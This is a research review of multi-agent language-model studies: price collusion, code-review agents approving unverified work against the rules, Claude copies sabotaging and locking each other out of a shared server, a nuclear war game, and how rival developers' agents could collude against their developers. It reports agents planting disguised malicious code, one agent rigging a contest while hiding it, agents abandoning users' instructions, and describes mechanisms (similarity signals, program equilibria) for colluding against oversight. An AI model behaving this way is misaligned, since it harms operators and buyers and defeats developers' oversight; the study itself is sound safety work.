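The scaffold also affects collusion. Claude Haiku 4.5 scored 0.79 in Lee's four-seller markets but only 0.19 in Lee and Park's three-seller ones, although a fourth seller should make collusion harder. Lee's agents saw 20 rounds of prices, while Lee and Park's saw only the previous round's prices and their own total profit. The longer price history may explain the difference, but the prompts also differed.

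*How language model agents reshape price competition* (Bichler, Hierhager and colleagues, 2026) provides some support for it. In the paper's main market, the cheapest seller wins every sale, and standard learning programs usually end up charging close to cost. Language-model agents that saw the full record of prices and chose one price each round kept prices high against agents with the same scaffold. Other agents saw only a summary of past results and chose probabilities for different prices, which the software used for 25 rounds. Their prices moved towards the competitive level.

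Bichler and colleagues also combined two kinds of scaffold in one market. An agent with the full record set a high price, and an agent that couldn't see its rival's prices learned how far below that price to stay. The first agent sometimes cut its price briefly to win sales, then raised it again. This pattern could keep both sellers' prices above cost. So two firms that use different scaffolds may still end up with high prices, even if neither planned it.

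### Replacing one of the colluders

An operator that discovers collusion might replace one of the agents with one from another company. This can work with Q-learning programs, because each fits its strategy to the rival it trained with and stops colluding when it meets a new one. *Sticky Collusion* (Cahyono, 2026) tested whether replacement also works with language models, using a task in which agents check each other's work.

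In Cahyono's experiment, two agents each examine a program for bugs, then approve or reject the other's assessment. They may approve only on the basis of a complete log of the other agent's work, but messages are limited to 200 characters and the log never fits. The rules therefore require them to reject, though approving usually earns more reward. Cahyono counts a round as collusive if both agents approve anyway. This is milder than price fixing, because the agents can't follow the rule and still accept good work. When Cahyono let complete logs through, colluding agents approved only 2 of 135 pieces of deliberately faulty work.

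After a pair of agents had colluded twice, Cahyono kept the reward in place but replaced one agent with a newcomer that had no memory of the earlier rounds. The table shows how many of 15 runs returned to collusion within five rounds when the newcomer ran on another developer's model. For comparison, it also shows pairs of the same two models in which both agents were new.

| Agent that stayed | Newcomer | One agent replaced | Both agents new |
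|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6-Luna | DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 12 | 5 |
| GPT-6-Luna | Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 6 | 1 |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | GPT-6-Luna | 14 | 9 |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 15 | 12 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | GPT-6-Luna | 7 | 2 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 15 | 9 |

Collusion returned in 69 of 90 runs when one agent was replaced and in 38 of 90 when two were. The newcomer's model made a large difference. DeepSeek newcomers quickly began approving unverified work, and they restored collusion more often than newcomers that ran on the remaining agent's own model. Bringing in another developer's agent can therefore make collusion more likely to return.

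Cahyono also stopped the reward in some runs, but tested only same-model newcomers in those runs. The newcomers never approved unverified work, so the pairs stopped colluding. The agents that stayed still approved unverified work in 56% to 99% of their verdicts, depending on the model. Erasing both agents' memories at that point ended collusion in every run.

A small pricing trial had a different result. Two GPT-6-Luna agents settled into a collusive price range in three of five markets. When Cahyono replaced one seller with a new copy, prices often rose above that range because new sellers opened near the highest price allowed. GPT-5 nano and GPT-5-mini also priced above the monopoly level in the experiments by Lee and by Keppo and colleagues. A firm or regulator that replaced a colluding agent with one of these models might end the collusion and still leave buyers paying more.

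### What competition law can reach

Competition law generally prohibits agreements between competitors, not high prices as such. If each seller independently keeps its price high, buyers may pay as much as they would to a cartel even though no one has broken the law. The agents that agreed on minimum prices in Anthropic's private channel would plainly have been price fixing if they were people. Matching prices on a public board is much closer to lawful behaviour. In either case, the operator may have asked only for profit, and it is unsettled who is liable when no person intended to collude. Bichler and colleagues avoid the word "collusion" for their own results because of its legal meaning.

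Competitors can also coordinate through a shared supplier, without contacting each other. Lawyers call this a hub-and-spoke arrangement, with the supplier as the hub. The US Justice Department's case against RealPage, whose software recommends rents to landlords, concerned such a supplier. Keppo and colleagues describe the settlement as aimed at the use of competitors' nonpublic information in pricing algorithms, and they argue that their experiment on unequal data supports this approach. The support is indirect, because they took data away from only one of two sellers, while a market-wide rule would take it from both. Their theory predicts that this would also make collusion harder, since neither seller could reliably tell when it was being undercut, but they didn't test it.

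A model developer can also be a common supplier. Two competing shops that use the same model may end up with similar prices even if the model passes no data between them. *Homogeneous Algorithms Can Reduce Competition in Personalized Pricing* (2025) studies firms that use algorithms to decide what to charge each customer, and treats correlation between those algorithms as a possible route to tacit collusion. If two sellers' models make the same estimate of what a customer will pay, the sellers may not undercut each other. Using models from different developers would reduce this similarity but not remove it, because those models often make the same mistakes.

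Keppo and colleagues suggest that authorities could encourage competing firms to use different kinds of algorithm. Their results support this for a language model paired with a Q-learning program, but Lee's results give little reason to expect the same when firms just buy models from different developers. Keppo and colleagues also want authorities reviewing a merger to consider whether it would give formerly separate pricing systems the same objectives, such as the same time horizon.

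Telling agents not to collude has had mixed results. One such instruction cut GPT-5-mini's average price from $2.31 to $1.04, close to cost and below the competitive level. But Lee reports that in the production game of Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues, a ban in the prompt didn't reduce collusion, while outside enforcement did. Sellers also have little incentive to add such an instruction, and outsiders would struggle to check whether they had. A marketplace can act without seeing any prompts. Keppo and colleagues cite work by Johnson and colleagues showing that a platform can destabilise collusion by steering buyers towards cheaper sellers.

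Lee's mixed markets also show why blame is hard to assign. A rule that punished whoever raised the price would fall mainly on the operator of the Gemini agent, although the operators of the DeepSeek and Claude agents gained more. Testing each model against copies of itself wouldn't reveal this imbalance. DeepSeek looked fairly competitive in such a test, but it earned the most of the four models in markets where another company's model kept the price high.

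## When do agents with incompatible goals fight, and how do the fights end?

Agents with incompatible instructions for the same piece of work can start sabotaging each other, even when they are copies of one model and nobody has told them to compete. How the fight ends depends heavily on the model. In an Anthropic experiment, one Claude model reached a truce in nearly every run, while most runs with two older models ended by force or never settled. A simulated nuclear crisis between models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google suggests that one restrained model can't keep the peace alone, but the simulation's rules rewarded escalation.

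### Three copies and one server

In an experiment based on behaviour it had seen in real use, Anthropic had three copies of one Claude model rewrite the same Python program without knowing of each other. Each copy had its own virtual machine, and the program was on a fourth. The target languages included Rust, Go and TypeScript. All three versions had to replace the same program, so at most one agent could fully succeed. Anthropic did 120 four-hour runs for each model.

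With every model tested, the fights began when agents mistook interference for deliberate obstruction. The agents then attacked each other's versions with increasingly aggressive methods, and some planted malicious code disguised as another agent's. By then, they were right to suspect each other of hostility.

Some agents saw force as a way to restore order. One Mythos Preview agent reasoned that locking the others out might harm real colleagues, but it weighed that harm against an endless fight that would leave the program unusable.

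### Force, passivity or truce

Anthropic sorts the fights into four groups by how they ended. A fight ended by force if one agent locked the others out, by passivity if all but one gave up, and by truce if all three agreed to stop. The fourth group contains the fights that never settled. The table summarises Anthropic's results for five models.

| Model | How its fights ended |
|---|---|
| Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 | Mostly by force or not at all, with dozens still unsettled after four hours |
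| Opus 4.8 | Mostly settled within two hours |
| Mythos Preview | Mostly settled within two hours, sometimes by force first and then by truce |
| Mythos 5 | 98% by truce, sometimes after one agent had used force |

Truce counts record only how each fight ended. Mythos 5 looks like the most peaceful model by this measure, with about 118 truces in 120 runs, but agents on both Mythos models often succeeded in locking the others out before they reversed this and negotiated. Anthropic concludes that restraint doesn't rise reliably with capability, and that more capable models can use force sooner. The evidence for this is what the Mythos agents did before their truces, since the newer models settled more of their fights than Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6. A lockout that an agent later reverses may still leave an operator with lost work and a broken service.

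Anthropic attributes the worst escalation, by Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6, to the models' repeated failure to consider what the other agents were trying to do. It also sees a tension in training, because developers want agents that overcome obstacles without help, but an agent that treats every obstacle as something to overcome will treat other agents that way too.

### Why they don't settle at once

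Political scientists have a similar puzzle about why states fight. *Rationalist explanations for war* (Fearon, 1995) starts from the fact that fighting harms both sides. If they could agree in advance to the result a fight would produce, both would avoid that harm. An explanation of war therefore has to show what stops them from agreeing.

Suppose that two parties can split $100 by agreement. They can also fight, in which case each pays $20 and has an even chance of winning the whole sum. Fighting is worth 0.5 × 100 − 20, or $30, to each of them, so both prefer any split that leaves each with more than $30. In general, let p be A's chance of winning, and let c_A and c_B be the costs of fighting as shares of what is at stake. If neither party likes to gamble, both prefer fighting less than any settlement that gives A a share between

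p − c_A and p + c_B

Fearon finds two convincing reasons why rational parties might still miss this range. One is private information that they have an incentive to misrepresent. If each side is certain that it would win, each values the fight at $80, and no split of $100 can satisfy both. A deal is also impossible whenever each side puts its chance of winning above 70%. The parties could compare what they know, but each gets a better deal by exaggerating its strength, so neither can fully believe the other.

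The agents in Anthropic's experiment had a simpler kind of private information, their instructions. At first, no agent had anything to gain by hiding that it had been told to use Rust or Go, but none knew there were other agents to tell. Their first attacks were therefore closer to a misunderstanding than to the strategic concealment Fearon describes, and many fights ended once the agents explained themselves. Later, agents did have an incentive to mislead, and they disguised their programs to protect them from attack.

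Fearon's other reason is a commitment problem, in which both sides would accept a settlement but at least one would later gain by breaking it. An agent that stops fighting gives the others a chance to install their own versions unopposed. No agent could bind the others to a truce, and some had enough access to the server to lock everyone else out. That access also made it valuable to strike first. If the first to strike in the $100 example had a 75% chance of winning, striking first would be worth $55 to either side. Splitting $100 can't give both sides $55, so each has a reason to attack first. A model that can carry out a lockout quickly has more to gain from striking first, which may help explain why the Mythos agents used force so early.

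Fearon's argument also assumes that whoever decides to fight bears some of the losses. He sets aside wars in which leaders enjoy the benefits while soldiers and citizens suffer the losses. An agent that follows its instruction literally may resemble such a leader, because the broken program and wasted computing time cost its operator money but don't count against the agent's goal. If c_A and c_B are both zero, the range of settlements shrinks to a single point. Training an agent to care about damage to other people's work would widen the range again, even if it didn't improve communication.

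Some disputes are also over things that seem impossible to divide, and the choice of language for a program that can run in only one may be an example. Fearon doubts that indivisibility often explains war, because parties can compensate the loser, take turns or draw lots. He mentions Mafia bosses who used lotteries to share out construction contracts. Powell (2006) argues that disputes over indivisible things are really commitment problems. On this view, a lottery could settle the choice of language if the losing agents accepted the result.

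### What changes between rival developers

If a Mythos 5 agent is willing to keep a truce, its copies probably are too, so standing down first is less risky when it faces one of them. It has much less reason to expect this of another developer's agent. It also has to guess how capable that agent is, which makes the mutual overconfidence Fearon describes more likely. Visible developer names could add to the mistrust, since agents in the voting games sided with their announced model family.

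The differences between the Claude models suggest that a mixed group may be only as peaceful as its most aggressive member, because any one agent can reject a truce and use force. If three agents each independently accept a truce with the same probability, that probability has to be about 99.3% to produce truces in 98% of runs. If one of them is replaced by an agent that accepts only half the time, the share of runs with a truce falls to about 49%.

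However, agents influence each other's decisions. A conciliatory agent might win over a hostile one by explaining the conflict and repairing the damage. One Opus 4.8 agent wrote that its peers had "behaved with integrity" and that it had behaved badly itself. A conciliatory agent could also give up, which would end the fight quickly and leave the aggressor with everything it wanted. Anthropic's experiment can't show which would happen, because every run used a single model.

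### A nuclear crisis with three developers' models

*AI Arms and Influence* (Payne, 2026) had models from rival developers confront each other as the leaders of two nuclear powers in a crisis. The models were GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash. Each pair of different models played six games, and each model played one game against a copy of itself, for a total of 21 games.

On every turn, both models assessed the situation, predicted the other's move, announced an intention and then chose an action, which could differ from the announcement. They chose at the same time from 30 options. The models saw a description of each option but not the number assigned to it: 0 for returning to pre-crisis positions, 100 for all-out conventional war, 450 for a first nuclear strike on a military target and 1,000 for an attack on the enemy's capital and cities. Eight options had negative numbers,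 ranging from symbolic concessions to surrender.

No model chose any of the eight concessions in any game. At least one side used nuclear weapons on the battlefield in 95% of games. Explicit threats made the opponent back down the next turn only 27% of the time.

The best evidence on mixed pairs comes from one scenario, in which allies watched to see whether a leader would stand firm. Payne compares three games.

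| Pair | Highest level reached | Turns |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 with GPT-5.2 | 125 | 40 |
| GPT-5.2 with Claude Sonnet 4 | 575 | 19 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 with Gemini 3 Flash | 850 | 16 |

When GPT played itself, neither side went beyond warning that it was considering nuclear weapons. When GPT played Claude, the conflict rose to a nuclear attack on a military base in the enemy's homeland. GPT didn't go above an escalation level of 250 in this scenario, so Claude was the one that escalated. This fits the idea that the more aggressive member of a pair sets the level of violence. But each pair played only one game, and the level stayed lower than when Claude played Gemini, perhaps because Claude had no need to go further against an opponent that held back.

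Even when Claude played itself, the game reached nuclear use on the fourth turn and ended on the seventh. That game can't be compared directly with GPT's game against itself because it used a different scenario, in which a rising power challenged a declining one.

It was also hard to predict which model would be the aggressive one. In nine games without a deadline, GPT's median peak was 175, and it lost all four games against other models. In twelve games with a deadline, its median peak was 900, and it won six of the eight against other models. Claude beat GPT in all three of their games without a deadline and lost all three with one, though Claude's median peak stayed near 850 in both conditions.

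This pattern resembles the problem of a known last round, where nobody can punish an attack afterwards. In one game, Claude was close to winning on the eleventh of twelve turns and thought GPT's resolve was weakening. GPT then threatened Claude's cities and won. A good reputation that GPT had earned in open-ended situations would have misled an opponent about what it might do near a deadline. Payne cautions that each deadline came with its own scenario, so the deadline may not be the only cause.

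Payne suspects that GPT's restraint came from OpenAI's use of human feedback in training, and that this training set a high threshold for violence rather than a ban. He can't confirm this without access to OpenAI's methods. He sees a parallel with an earlier prisoner's dilemma tournament he ran with Baptiste Alloui-Cros, in which OpenAI's models stayed cooperative even when hostile opponents exploited them.

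### How much a crisis game can predict

The rules explain some of the violence. *Trigger-Happy AI?*, a personal newsletter written with the help of AI models, objects that the game was zero-sum and gave the players no incentive to de-escalate. This is largely correct. Territory moved towards whichever side had escalated more, and a side that gained enough of it won. Fighting wore down both sides' forces, which gave them some reason for restraint, but a side that conceded while the other kept escalating lost territory. In one scenario, the players were also told that whoever struck first would probably survive. The absence of concessions is therefore weak evidence of what a model would do where both sides could gain from a settlement. The differences between the models are more informative, because all of them played under the same rules and GPT often held back even when this made it lose.

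The forum post *Strategic nuclear war twice as likely to occur by accident* criticizes another rule, under which the simulation had a 5 to 15% chance of replacing any nuclear move with a more extreme one. Only the model that made the move would know it had been replaced. This rule caused two of the three all-out nuclear attacks, both by GPT, which had chosen less extreme moves. Gemini chose the third attack deliberately. The rule makes GPT look more violent than it was, but it reproduces a problem that also occurred on Anthropic's server, where agents mistook unintended interference for an attack.

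The sample is small. Some of the contrast between the models may also come from their age rather than their developer, because Anthropic had released a successor to Claude Sonnet 4 before the other two came out. The study had not yet gone through peer review, according to Live Science's *AI war games almost always escalate to nuclear strikes, simulation shows*.

More basically, answers in a simulated crisis may not reflect a stable tendency at all. According to *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (2026), Shrivastava and colleagues found that models made different decisions when the researchers reworded a crisis prompt or ran it again. Touchent found that some models recommended a nuclear strike far less often when they reasoned in Japanese instead of English. A model may also treat a war between two invented states as a story and continue it the way Cold War fiction would. Anthropic's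 agents were doing ordinary programming work with real tools, so their conduct is a better guide to how deployed agents behave. Repeating that experiment with one agent from each of three developers would be more useful than running another war game.

### Ways to end a fight

The agents that reached truces explained their instructions to each other, removed their malicious code, apologised or asked a human to decide, often combining these methods. In several runs, Mythos 5 agents instead held a contest to see which language gave the fastest program.

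An agent needs only a place to write to explain its instructions to another agent. The agents used notes attached to their code changes, or text files on the server. Agents from rival companies could do the same, but their operators may want to keep the instructions secret, and an agent can lie about them. *Agentic Workflows for Resolving Conflict Over Shared Resources* (2026) proposes a way for agents to settle such disputes without revealing confidential information. It lists fragmented authority, incompatible goals, shared resources, incomplete information and bad timing among the usual causes of conflict.

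Undoing damage doesn't require a common authority either. It can also help build trust, because an agent that restores the others' access also restores their ability to strike back. But models are bad at finishing this kind of work. *CLASHarness* (Lai, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) tested 15 models on 600 computer tasks in which other agents' reports were outdated or contradictory. The best model, GPT-6 Astra, met all the requirements in only 28.7% of the tasks. Leading models failed more than 58% of the closing steps, such as releasing a lock on a shared file or handing over a task. The other agents' messages were written in advance and the tasks pointed out the contradiction, so these failures reflect a lack of skill more than hostility. After a real fight, though, if an agent forgot to release a lock, a rival could easily think it had broken its promise on purpose.

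Lai and colleagues also found that weaker models blindly followed misleading reports, while stronger ones checked them against the evidence. This matters when an agent says it has cleaned up, because another developer's agent has little reason to believe it without checking the evidence.

Calling a human works best when that person has authority over every agent involved. The owner of a shared server, for example, can decide which language to use and overrule all three agents. If each agent calls its own company instead, the companies may disagree for the same reasons as their agents. Stopping all the agents while the companies talk would still limit the damage.

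Agents can also settle a conflict without an authority by agreeing to a contest, but only while the losers accept the result. In Anthropic's runs, the agents working in Go and TypeScript conceded to the Rust agent and abandoned their users' instructions. The Rust agent had looked for criteria that seemed neutral but would probably favour Rust, and reminded itself not to be caught doing so, so even a peaceful contest can reward the more cunning agent. If the agents had worked for rival firms, a losing agent may have had no right to concede, and its firm could have rejected the result and sent a new agent to start again.

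A platform can solve the commitment problem by controlling access. It could let only the winner of a contest change the program, or prevent agents from blocking each other's accounts. Fearon contrasts states, which have no authority above them, with people in a well-ordered country, where the threat of punishment makes organised violence dangerous. The agents on Anthropic's server were closer to the states. Rival firms would rarely give each other's agents that much control over a shared machine, so their agents would more likely fight over things both can already change, such as pages on an open wiki. The wiki's owner can still ban accounts, but as the German wiki showed, that is difficult when agents can keep returning under new names.

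## Could agents of rival developers side with each other against their developers?

Agents with incompatible goals can still have a common interest, such as avoiding retraining. Suppose agents from two developers are both misaligned, meaning they pursue aims that neither their developers nor their operators wanted. They would have reason to act together against their developers only if each gained more from the alliance than from its ordinary work and could rely on the other to do its part. A common interest could provide that gain, but agents from different developers currently have little basis for relying on each other. The agents that attacked Hugging Face may have cooperated for the simpler reason that training had given them a habit of deferring to other agents, and other developers may be training the same habit into their models.

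To see when both agents would gain, suppose that they want the same resources for different purposes. Together they obtain them with probability s and divide them, and if they fail, both get nothing. Let all the resources be worth 1 to either agent, and let staying loyal be worth v_A to one and v_B to the other. Agent A joins for a share x when sx > v_A, and agent B joins when s(1 − x) > v_B. A division that satisfies both exists only if

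s > v_A + v_B

If an alliance had a 50% chance of success and loyalty were worth 0.1 to each agent, both would gain from any division that gave each of them more than 20%. If loyalty were worth 0.3 to each, no division would satisfy both, because each would need more than 60%. Agents with different goals could also gain from an alliance, unless their goals were exactly opposite, because then whatever helped one would hurt the other just as much.

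Even when two agents would both gain from colluding, each may do better by betraying the other. Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues (2026), in *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory*, treat collusion as a prisoner's dilemma when each agent would profit from reporting its partner, with colluding as mutual cooperation. An agent might trust its partner because it has read the partner's code, because it expects the partner to reason as it does, or because they have made a deal that both have reason to keep.

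### Reading the partner's code

In one version of the prisoner's dilemma, each player submits a program that can read the other player's program before choosing. Tennenholtz (2004) called a pair of programs a program equilibrium if neither player could do better by submitting a different one. One such program, CliqueBot, cooperates if the other program's text is identical to its own and defects otherwise. With the payoffs used earlier (5, 3, 1 and 0), two players who submit CliqueBot get 3 points each. If one of them switches to any other program, CliqueBot defects and that player gets at most 1.

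CliqueBot would be useless between rival developers, because two separately written programs would never match exactly. Bárász and colleagues (2014) studied programs that instead try to prove how their opponents will behave. Duclaux and colleagues describe a later example, DupocBot ("defect unless proof of cooperation"), which cooperates only if it finds a proof, up to a fixed length, that its opponent will cooperate with it. No opponent can exploit DupocBot as long as the proof system proves only true statements.

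Two DupocBots cooperate with each other if the length limit is high enough, even though each is waiting for a proof that the other will cooperate. The reason is a result in logic called Löb's theorem, which says that a system able to prove "if X has a proof, then X is true" can also prove X. Here, X is the statement that both programs cooperate. If X has a short enough proof, both programs find it and cooperate, which makes X true. The proof system can verify this reasoning, so by Löb's theorem it can also prove X, and both programs find that proof. Because real programs can search only for proofs of limited length, the full argument needs a version of the theorem that takes proof length into account.

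Even complete access to agents' code doesn't make their behaviour easy to predict. *Cooperative and uncooperative institution designs* (Critch, Dennis and Russell, 2022) gives examples of programs that seem bound to defect against each other but in fact cooperate.

Language models can read short programs fairly well. Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner (2025), in *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games*, gave models the code of 239 strategies for the repeated prisoner's dilemma and asked whether each would cooperate for ten rounds with a partner that always cooperated. The best model, OpenAI's o4-mini, was right 88% of the time when the researchers hid the strategies' names and 84% when they scrambled every name in the code. An error rate above 10% would still be high for an agent that could lose everything if its partner betrayed it. The researchers then had agents write programs for repeated games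 after reading their opponent's previous program. Agents told to deceive did not do much better than their opponents. Every agent in those games ran on Moonshot's Kimi K2, so the results don't cover agents from different developers.

These programs are a page or so of readable code, while an agent's behaviour comes mostly from billions of numerical weights. Nobody can tell from the weights what a model will do, let alone prove it. *Similarity-based cooperative equilibrium* (Oesterheld and colleagues, 2022) adds that if two models were to read each other, at least one would have to take in a model as large as itself, whereas successful models are usually far larger than their inputs. Many developers also keep their weights secret. Even if an agent received a file of weights, it would need to confirm that its partner was running them, and the partner's behaviour would also depend on its instructions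 and context.

Two agents could avoid this problem by writing short programs to act for them. But such a program binds an agent only in the moves the program controls, so an agent could let its program cooperate and still report its partner some other way.

However, programs can achieve some cooperation without full access to each other's code. Duclaux and colleagues also studied programs that receive only probabilities for which program their opponent might be. In their prisoner's dilemma experiments, the programs could sustain more cooperation when these probabilities revealed more about the opponent. Cooperation also increased in simulations where successful programs became more common. The researchers suggest that limiting what agents know about each other may help prevent collusion. Hiding the names of model families prevented factions in the voting games, so it might help here too.

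### Expecting the partner to choose alike

Superrationality, Hofstadter's idea that an agent can treat its own choice as evidence of a similar agent's, requires no access to code. Suppose that the other player makes the same choice with probability q, whichever choice that is. Cooperating then gives an average of 3q points, since the agent gets 3 if the choices match and 0 if they don't. Defecting gives q + 5(1 − q), or 5 − 4q. Cooperating is better when

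3q > 5 − 4q

which means that q must exceed 5/7, or about 71%.

This way of deciding is called evidential decision theory. A causal decision theorist objects that an agent's choice does not change what the other player does, so defecting still gives the agent a better outcome, even if q is 100%. Defenders of superrationality find this objection less convincing when both agents run on the same model. In *Do LLMs Take Care of Their Own?*, Kundu, Tewolde and colleagues (2026) point to Yudkowsky and Soares's functional decision theory, under which two agents' choices may be logically linked, not just correlated. The dispute matters in practice because models differ in which decision theory they favour. Kundu and colleagues cite Anthropic's finding that more capable models tend to favour evidential decision theory more.

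A high rate of matching choices isn't enough by itself. As with quiz answers, two models that independently defect nine times in ten match 82% of the time by chance alone. Cooperating with such a partner would give 0.3 points on average, and defecting would give 1.4. What matters is how strongly the choices are correlated. If both models cooperate with probability p and their choices have a correlation of ρ, cooperating is better when

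ρ > (1 + p)/(3 + p)

The required correlation is about 1/3 for models that almost never cooperate and about 1/2 for models that almost always do. For models that cooperate half the time (p = 1/2), it is 3/7, which corresponds to the matching rate of 5/7.

Copies of one model in the same situation may well exceed this threshold. For models from different developers, Kim and colleagues' study of shared mistakes gives a rough indication. Chance-corrected agreement on wrong answers was about 0.40 on one leaderboard and 0.33 on the other, near the bottom of the required range. But tempting wrong options inflate these figures, and answering a quiz is very different from deciding whether to betray a partner. Two companies' agents would also have different instructions and histories. Misalignment could weaken the correlation further, since a fault in one company's training may be absent from the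 other's. Common lineage therefore gives such agents some reason to expect similar choices from each other, but probably not enough to justify taking a large risk.

An outside signal could strengthen that expectation. Oesterheld and colleagues describe programs that receive only a noisy measure of how different they are and cooperate if it is below a threshold. In their example, mutual cooperation gives 3 points each, mutual defection gives 1 each, and a lone defector gets 4 while its partner gets 0. The noise adds between 0 and 1 to the true difference. If both programs use a threshold of 1, they always cooperate. If one player lowers its program's threshold to 0.9, both programs receive a larger measured difference, on average. That player's program then defects 20% of the time and the other defects 10% of the time. The player who made the change does worse as a result, averaging 2.9 points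 instead of 3.

A causal decision theorist can accept this argument, because changing a program changes the number that the other program sees. But the players in this model are people or companies that choose which program to submit, whereas a misaligned agent didn't choose its own weights. The agents would also need a trustworthy source for the number, and a developer has no reason to help its agents collude against it. Even in the model, when Oesterheld and colleagues started the programs at random and trained each to respond as profitably as possible to the other, they generally learned to defect. The programs cooperated after extra training that taught them to cooperate with copies.

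### What models do with a similarity score

Kundu and colleagues tested whether language models respond to such signals. They gave nine models from seven developers a score for their similarity to the other player in a one-round prisoner's dilemma, ranging from 0% to 100% in steps of 10 points. Without a score, every model except the older GPT-4o almost always defected. When given a score, six models always defected at 0%, reached full cooperation somewhere between 60% and 80%, and always cooperated at 100%. GPT-5.4 mini defected at every score. Claude Haiku 4.5 cooperated in seven of ten trials at 80% and less often at every other score.

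In their written reasoning, the models mostly cited their own payoff and hardly ever mentioned the common good. They mentioned superrationality more often as the score rose. Kundu and colleagues also cite a finding that cooperation depends on whether a model expects its partner to reason as it does, not on whether the two are the same model. This kind of cooperation may therefore not require a shared developer.

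The researchers then gave five models real scores, based on how similarly they answered questions about personality, morality, decision theory and expert knowledge. Scores between different models mostly ranged from 62% to 99%. When the score was how often the models' answers agreed on the personality or moral questions, the players achieved about 72% of the possible gain from cooperation. When the score came from the expert questions, on which the models agreed much less, the players almost always defected.

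These scores are a weak reason for models to trust each other. Agreement on moral questions may mean only that both models have learned the approved answer, and it can be high, like the 82% in the example above, without helping to predict one model's choice from the other's. The models rarely accounted for such problems. Gemini and Claude still cooperated more at higher scores when the researchers said the scores came from comparing random dice rolls or coin tosses. DeepSeek and Google's Gemma mostly ignored the random scores, but still cooperated in about 25% and 67% of cases, respectively, when the score was 100%. Kundu and colleagues warn that someone could use fabricated scores to manipulate deployed agents. A developer could also use a fake partner to easily catch an agent willing to collude with anything that seemed similar.

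Similarity also led to much less cooperation when there were more than two players, so it would probably do less to keep a large swarm cooperating than a pair.

### Striking a bargain

Agents that can neither read each other's code nor count on similar reasoning might still agree to divide the gains from cooperating, but one difficulty is choosing which agreement to make. The Center on Long-Term Risk's *Coordination challenges for preventing AI conflict* gives the example of two people, one who prefers Bach and one who prefers Stravinsky, who would both rather attend either concert together than go alone. If each insists on their favourite, they end up going alone. Two misaligned agents would have the same problem if many divisions were acceptable to both and each held out for more.

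Current models can often overcome this when they have time to talk. All 1,440 of Liang and Xu's negotiations between rival developers' models ended in a deal. But those deals were binding, and no court or platform would enforce a secret agreement between agents plotting against their developers. Such agents would therefore lack enforceable contracts, which were among the most effective ways to produce cooperation when Kundu and colleagues compared similarity signals with other methods.

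Agents that deal with each other repeatedly can cooperate without an enforcer, because each risks losing later gains if it cheats. Cahyono's code-review experiment suggests that this can work across developers. Pairs of different models often came to approve each other's work against the rules while they were rewarded for it. But those agents were rewarded immediately and had little reason to betray each other, whereas an alliance against developers might benefit its members only much later. An agent that remembers nothing after its task, and whose developer may replace it within months, can't count on being around to benefit.

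### Can developers keep their agents from colluding?

Drexler (2019) argues in *Reframing Superintelligence* that developers can arrange many diverse AI systems so that deceptive collusion becomes difficult or practically impossible. He disputes the claim by some researchers that very capable systems would inevitably collude, which would make it pointless to use one to check another. In his design, some systems propose answers and others look for faults. They have different information and objectives, communicate only through limited channels, and handle each question without memory of earlier ones. In his later essay *AI Safety Without Trusting AI*, competing AI systems advise people, who choose between plans.

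The table lists the conditions that Drexler thinks help or hinder collusion and applies them to rival developers' agents that meet on the open internet.

| Helps collusion | Hinders collusion | Agents on the open internet |
|---|---|---|
| Few participants | Many participants | Often many |
| A plan that survives a defector | A plan that one defector can ruin | Varies with the plan |
| Similar histories and objectives | Different histories, opposed objectives | Overlapping training, different operators |
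| Free communication | Few, limited channels | Mostly free |
| Repeated decisions, visible actions | Single decisions, little visibility | Often repeated and public |
| Common knowledge of the situation | No such knowledge | Little reliable knowledge of who trained whom |

The number of participants matters most when one defector can ruin the plan. If 20 agents each have a 95% chance of keeping a secret and decide independently, the secret survives only 36% of the time, compared with 95% if they are copies that always decide alike. Using models from several developers should make such a plan more likely to fail, provided their decisions are less correlated than those of copies.

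Rewarding agents for exposing their partners would make secrets even harder to keep. In the earlier formula, the reward raises the value of staying loyal to the developer. But it works only if the agent trusts the developer to deliver it. It may also encourage false accusations, so the developer would need to check the evidence before giving the reward.

People who expect collusion reply that designers can't count on systems much more intelligent than themselves to stay divided. If all the systems would gain from cooperating, they may find a way that no human thought of. For example, each might predict how the others will reason, then cooperate if it expects enough of them to do the same. On this view, the systems don't need similar goals to form an alliance, but they do need to predict each other well. Humans would be left out because they couldn't predict the systems well enough to take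 part.

This reply is strongest for a few highly capable systems that can interact freely. Drexler claims only that some arrangements can prevent collusion, so the reply doesn't refute him. Critics would have to show that collusion would emerge under every workable arrangement, including one with many specialised systems and little contact between them. It is also unclear why systems with different goals should side with each other rather than with people. A developer can also offer an agent a bargain, but may struggle to make a promise the agent believes.

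Drexler's argument is less reassuring when rival developers' agents meet by chance, because it depends on someone designing the arrangement. Nobody controls the channels, memories and objectives of every agent on the open internet. The main obstacles to collusion there are currently that agents are uncertain about each other and have different instructions. Both obstacles could weaken as agents become easier to identify and work together more often.

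### Deference instead of a plot

All these arguments assume that an agent weighs what it would gain and whether it can trust its partner. The attack on Hugging Face suggests that agents may collude without doing either. OpenAI says it intends its agents to stay isolated from each other in most training and evaluation settings. But in some training samples, a model can act as an orchestrator and delegate work to subagents, which can then communicate with each other.

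According to Anderson, OpenAI partly blames such subagent training for its agents' deference to other agents. The training plausibly has this effect because following the orchestrator's assignments usually helps complete the task and so earns a reward. The developer wants the model to learn to follow only agents that have authority over it. But if every assignment in training comes from a legitimate orchestrator, the model gets the same reward for learning to follow any agent that hands out work. Its behavior will differ from what the developer wanted only when an agent without authority gives assignments, as one did on the message board that OpenAI's agents improvised.

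The evidence for this explanation is limited. Anderson doesn't cite a comparison between models with and without subagent training. The agents on the board may also have been unusually willing to join in, because an agent was unlikely to find the board unless it was already looking for ways to cheat. Anderson thinks this may explain why there is no evidence so far that any agent tried to report or stop the swarm.

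A deferential agent may behave well until another agent asks it for something harmful, whereas an agent with a hidden long-term goal would pursue that goal in many settings and choose allies that served it. The Hugging Face swarm aimed only to do well on its test, and nothing in Anderson's account suggests that its agents were pursuing a lasting plan against OpenAI. Anderson is less worried by deference from subagent training than by a general strategy that models learned because it helps them achieve their own ends.

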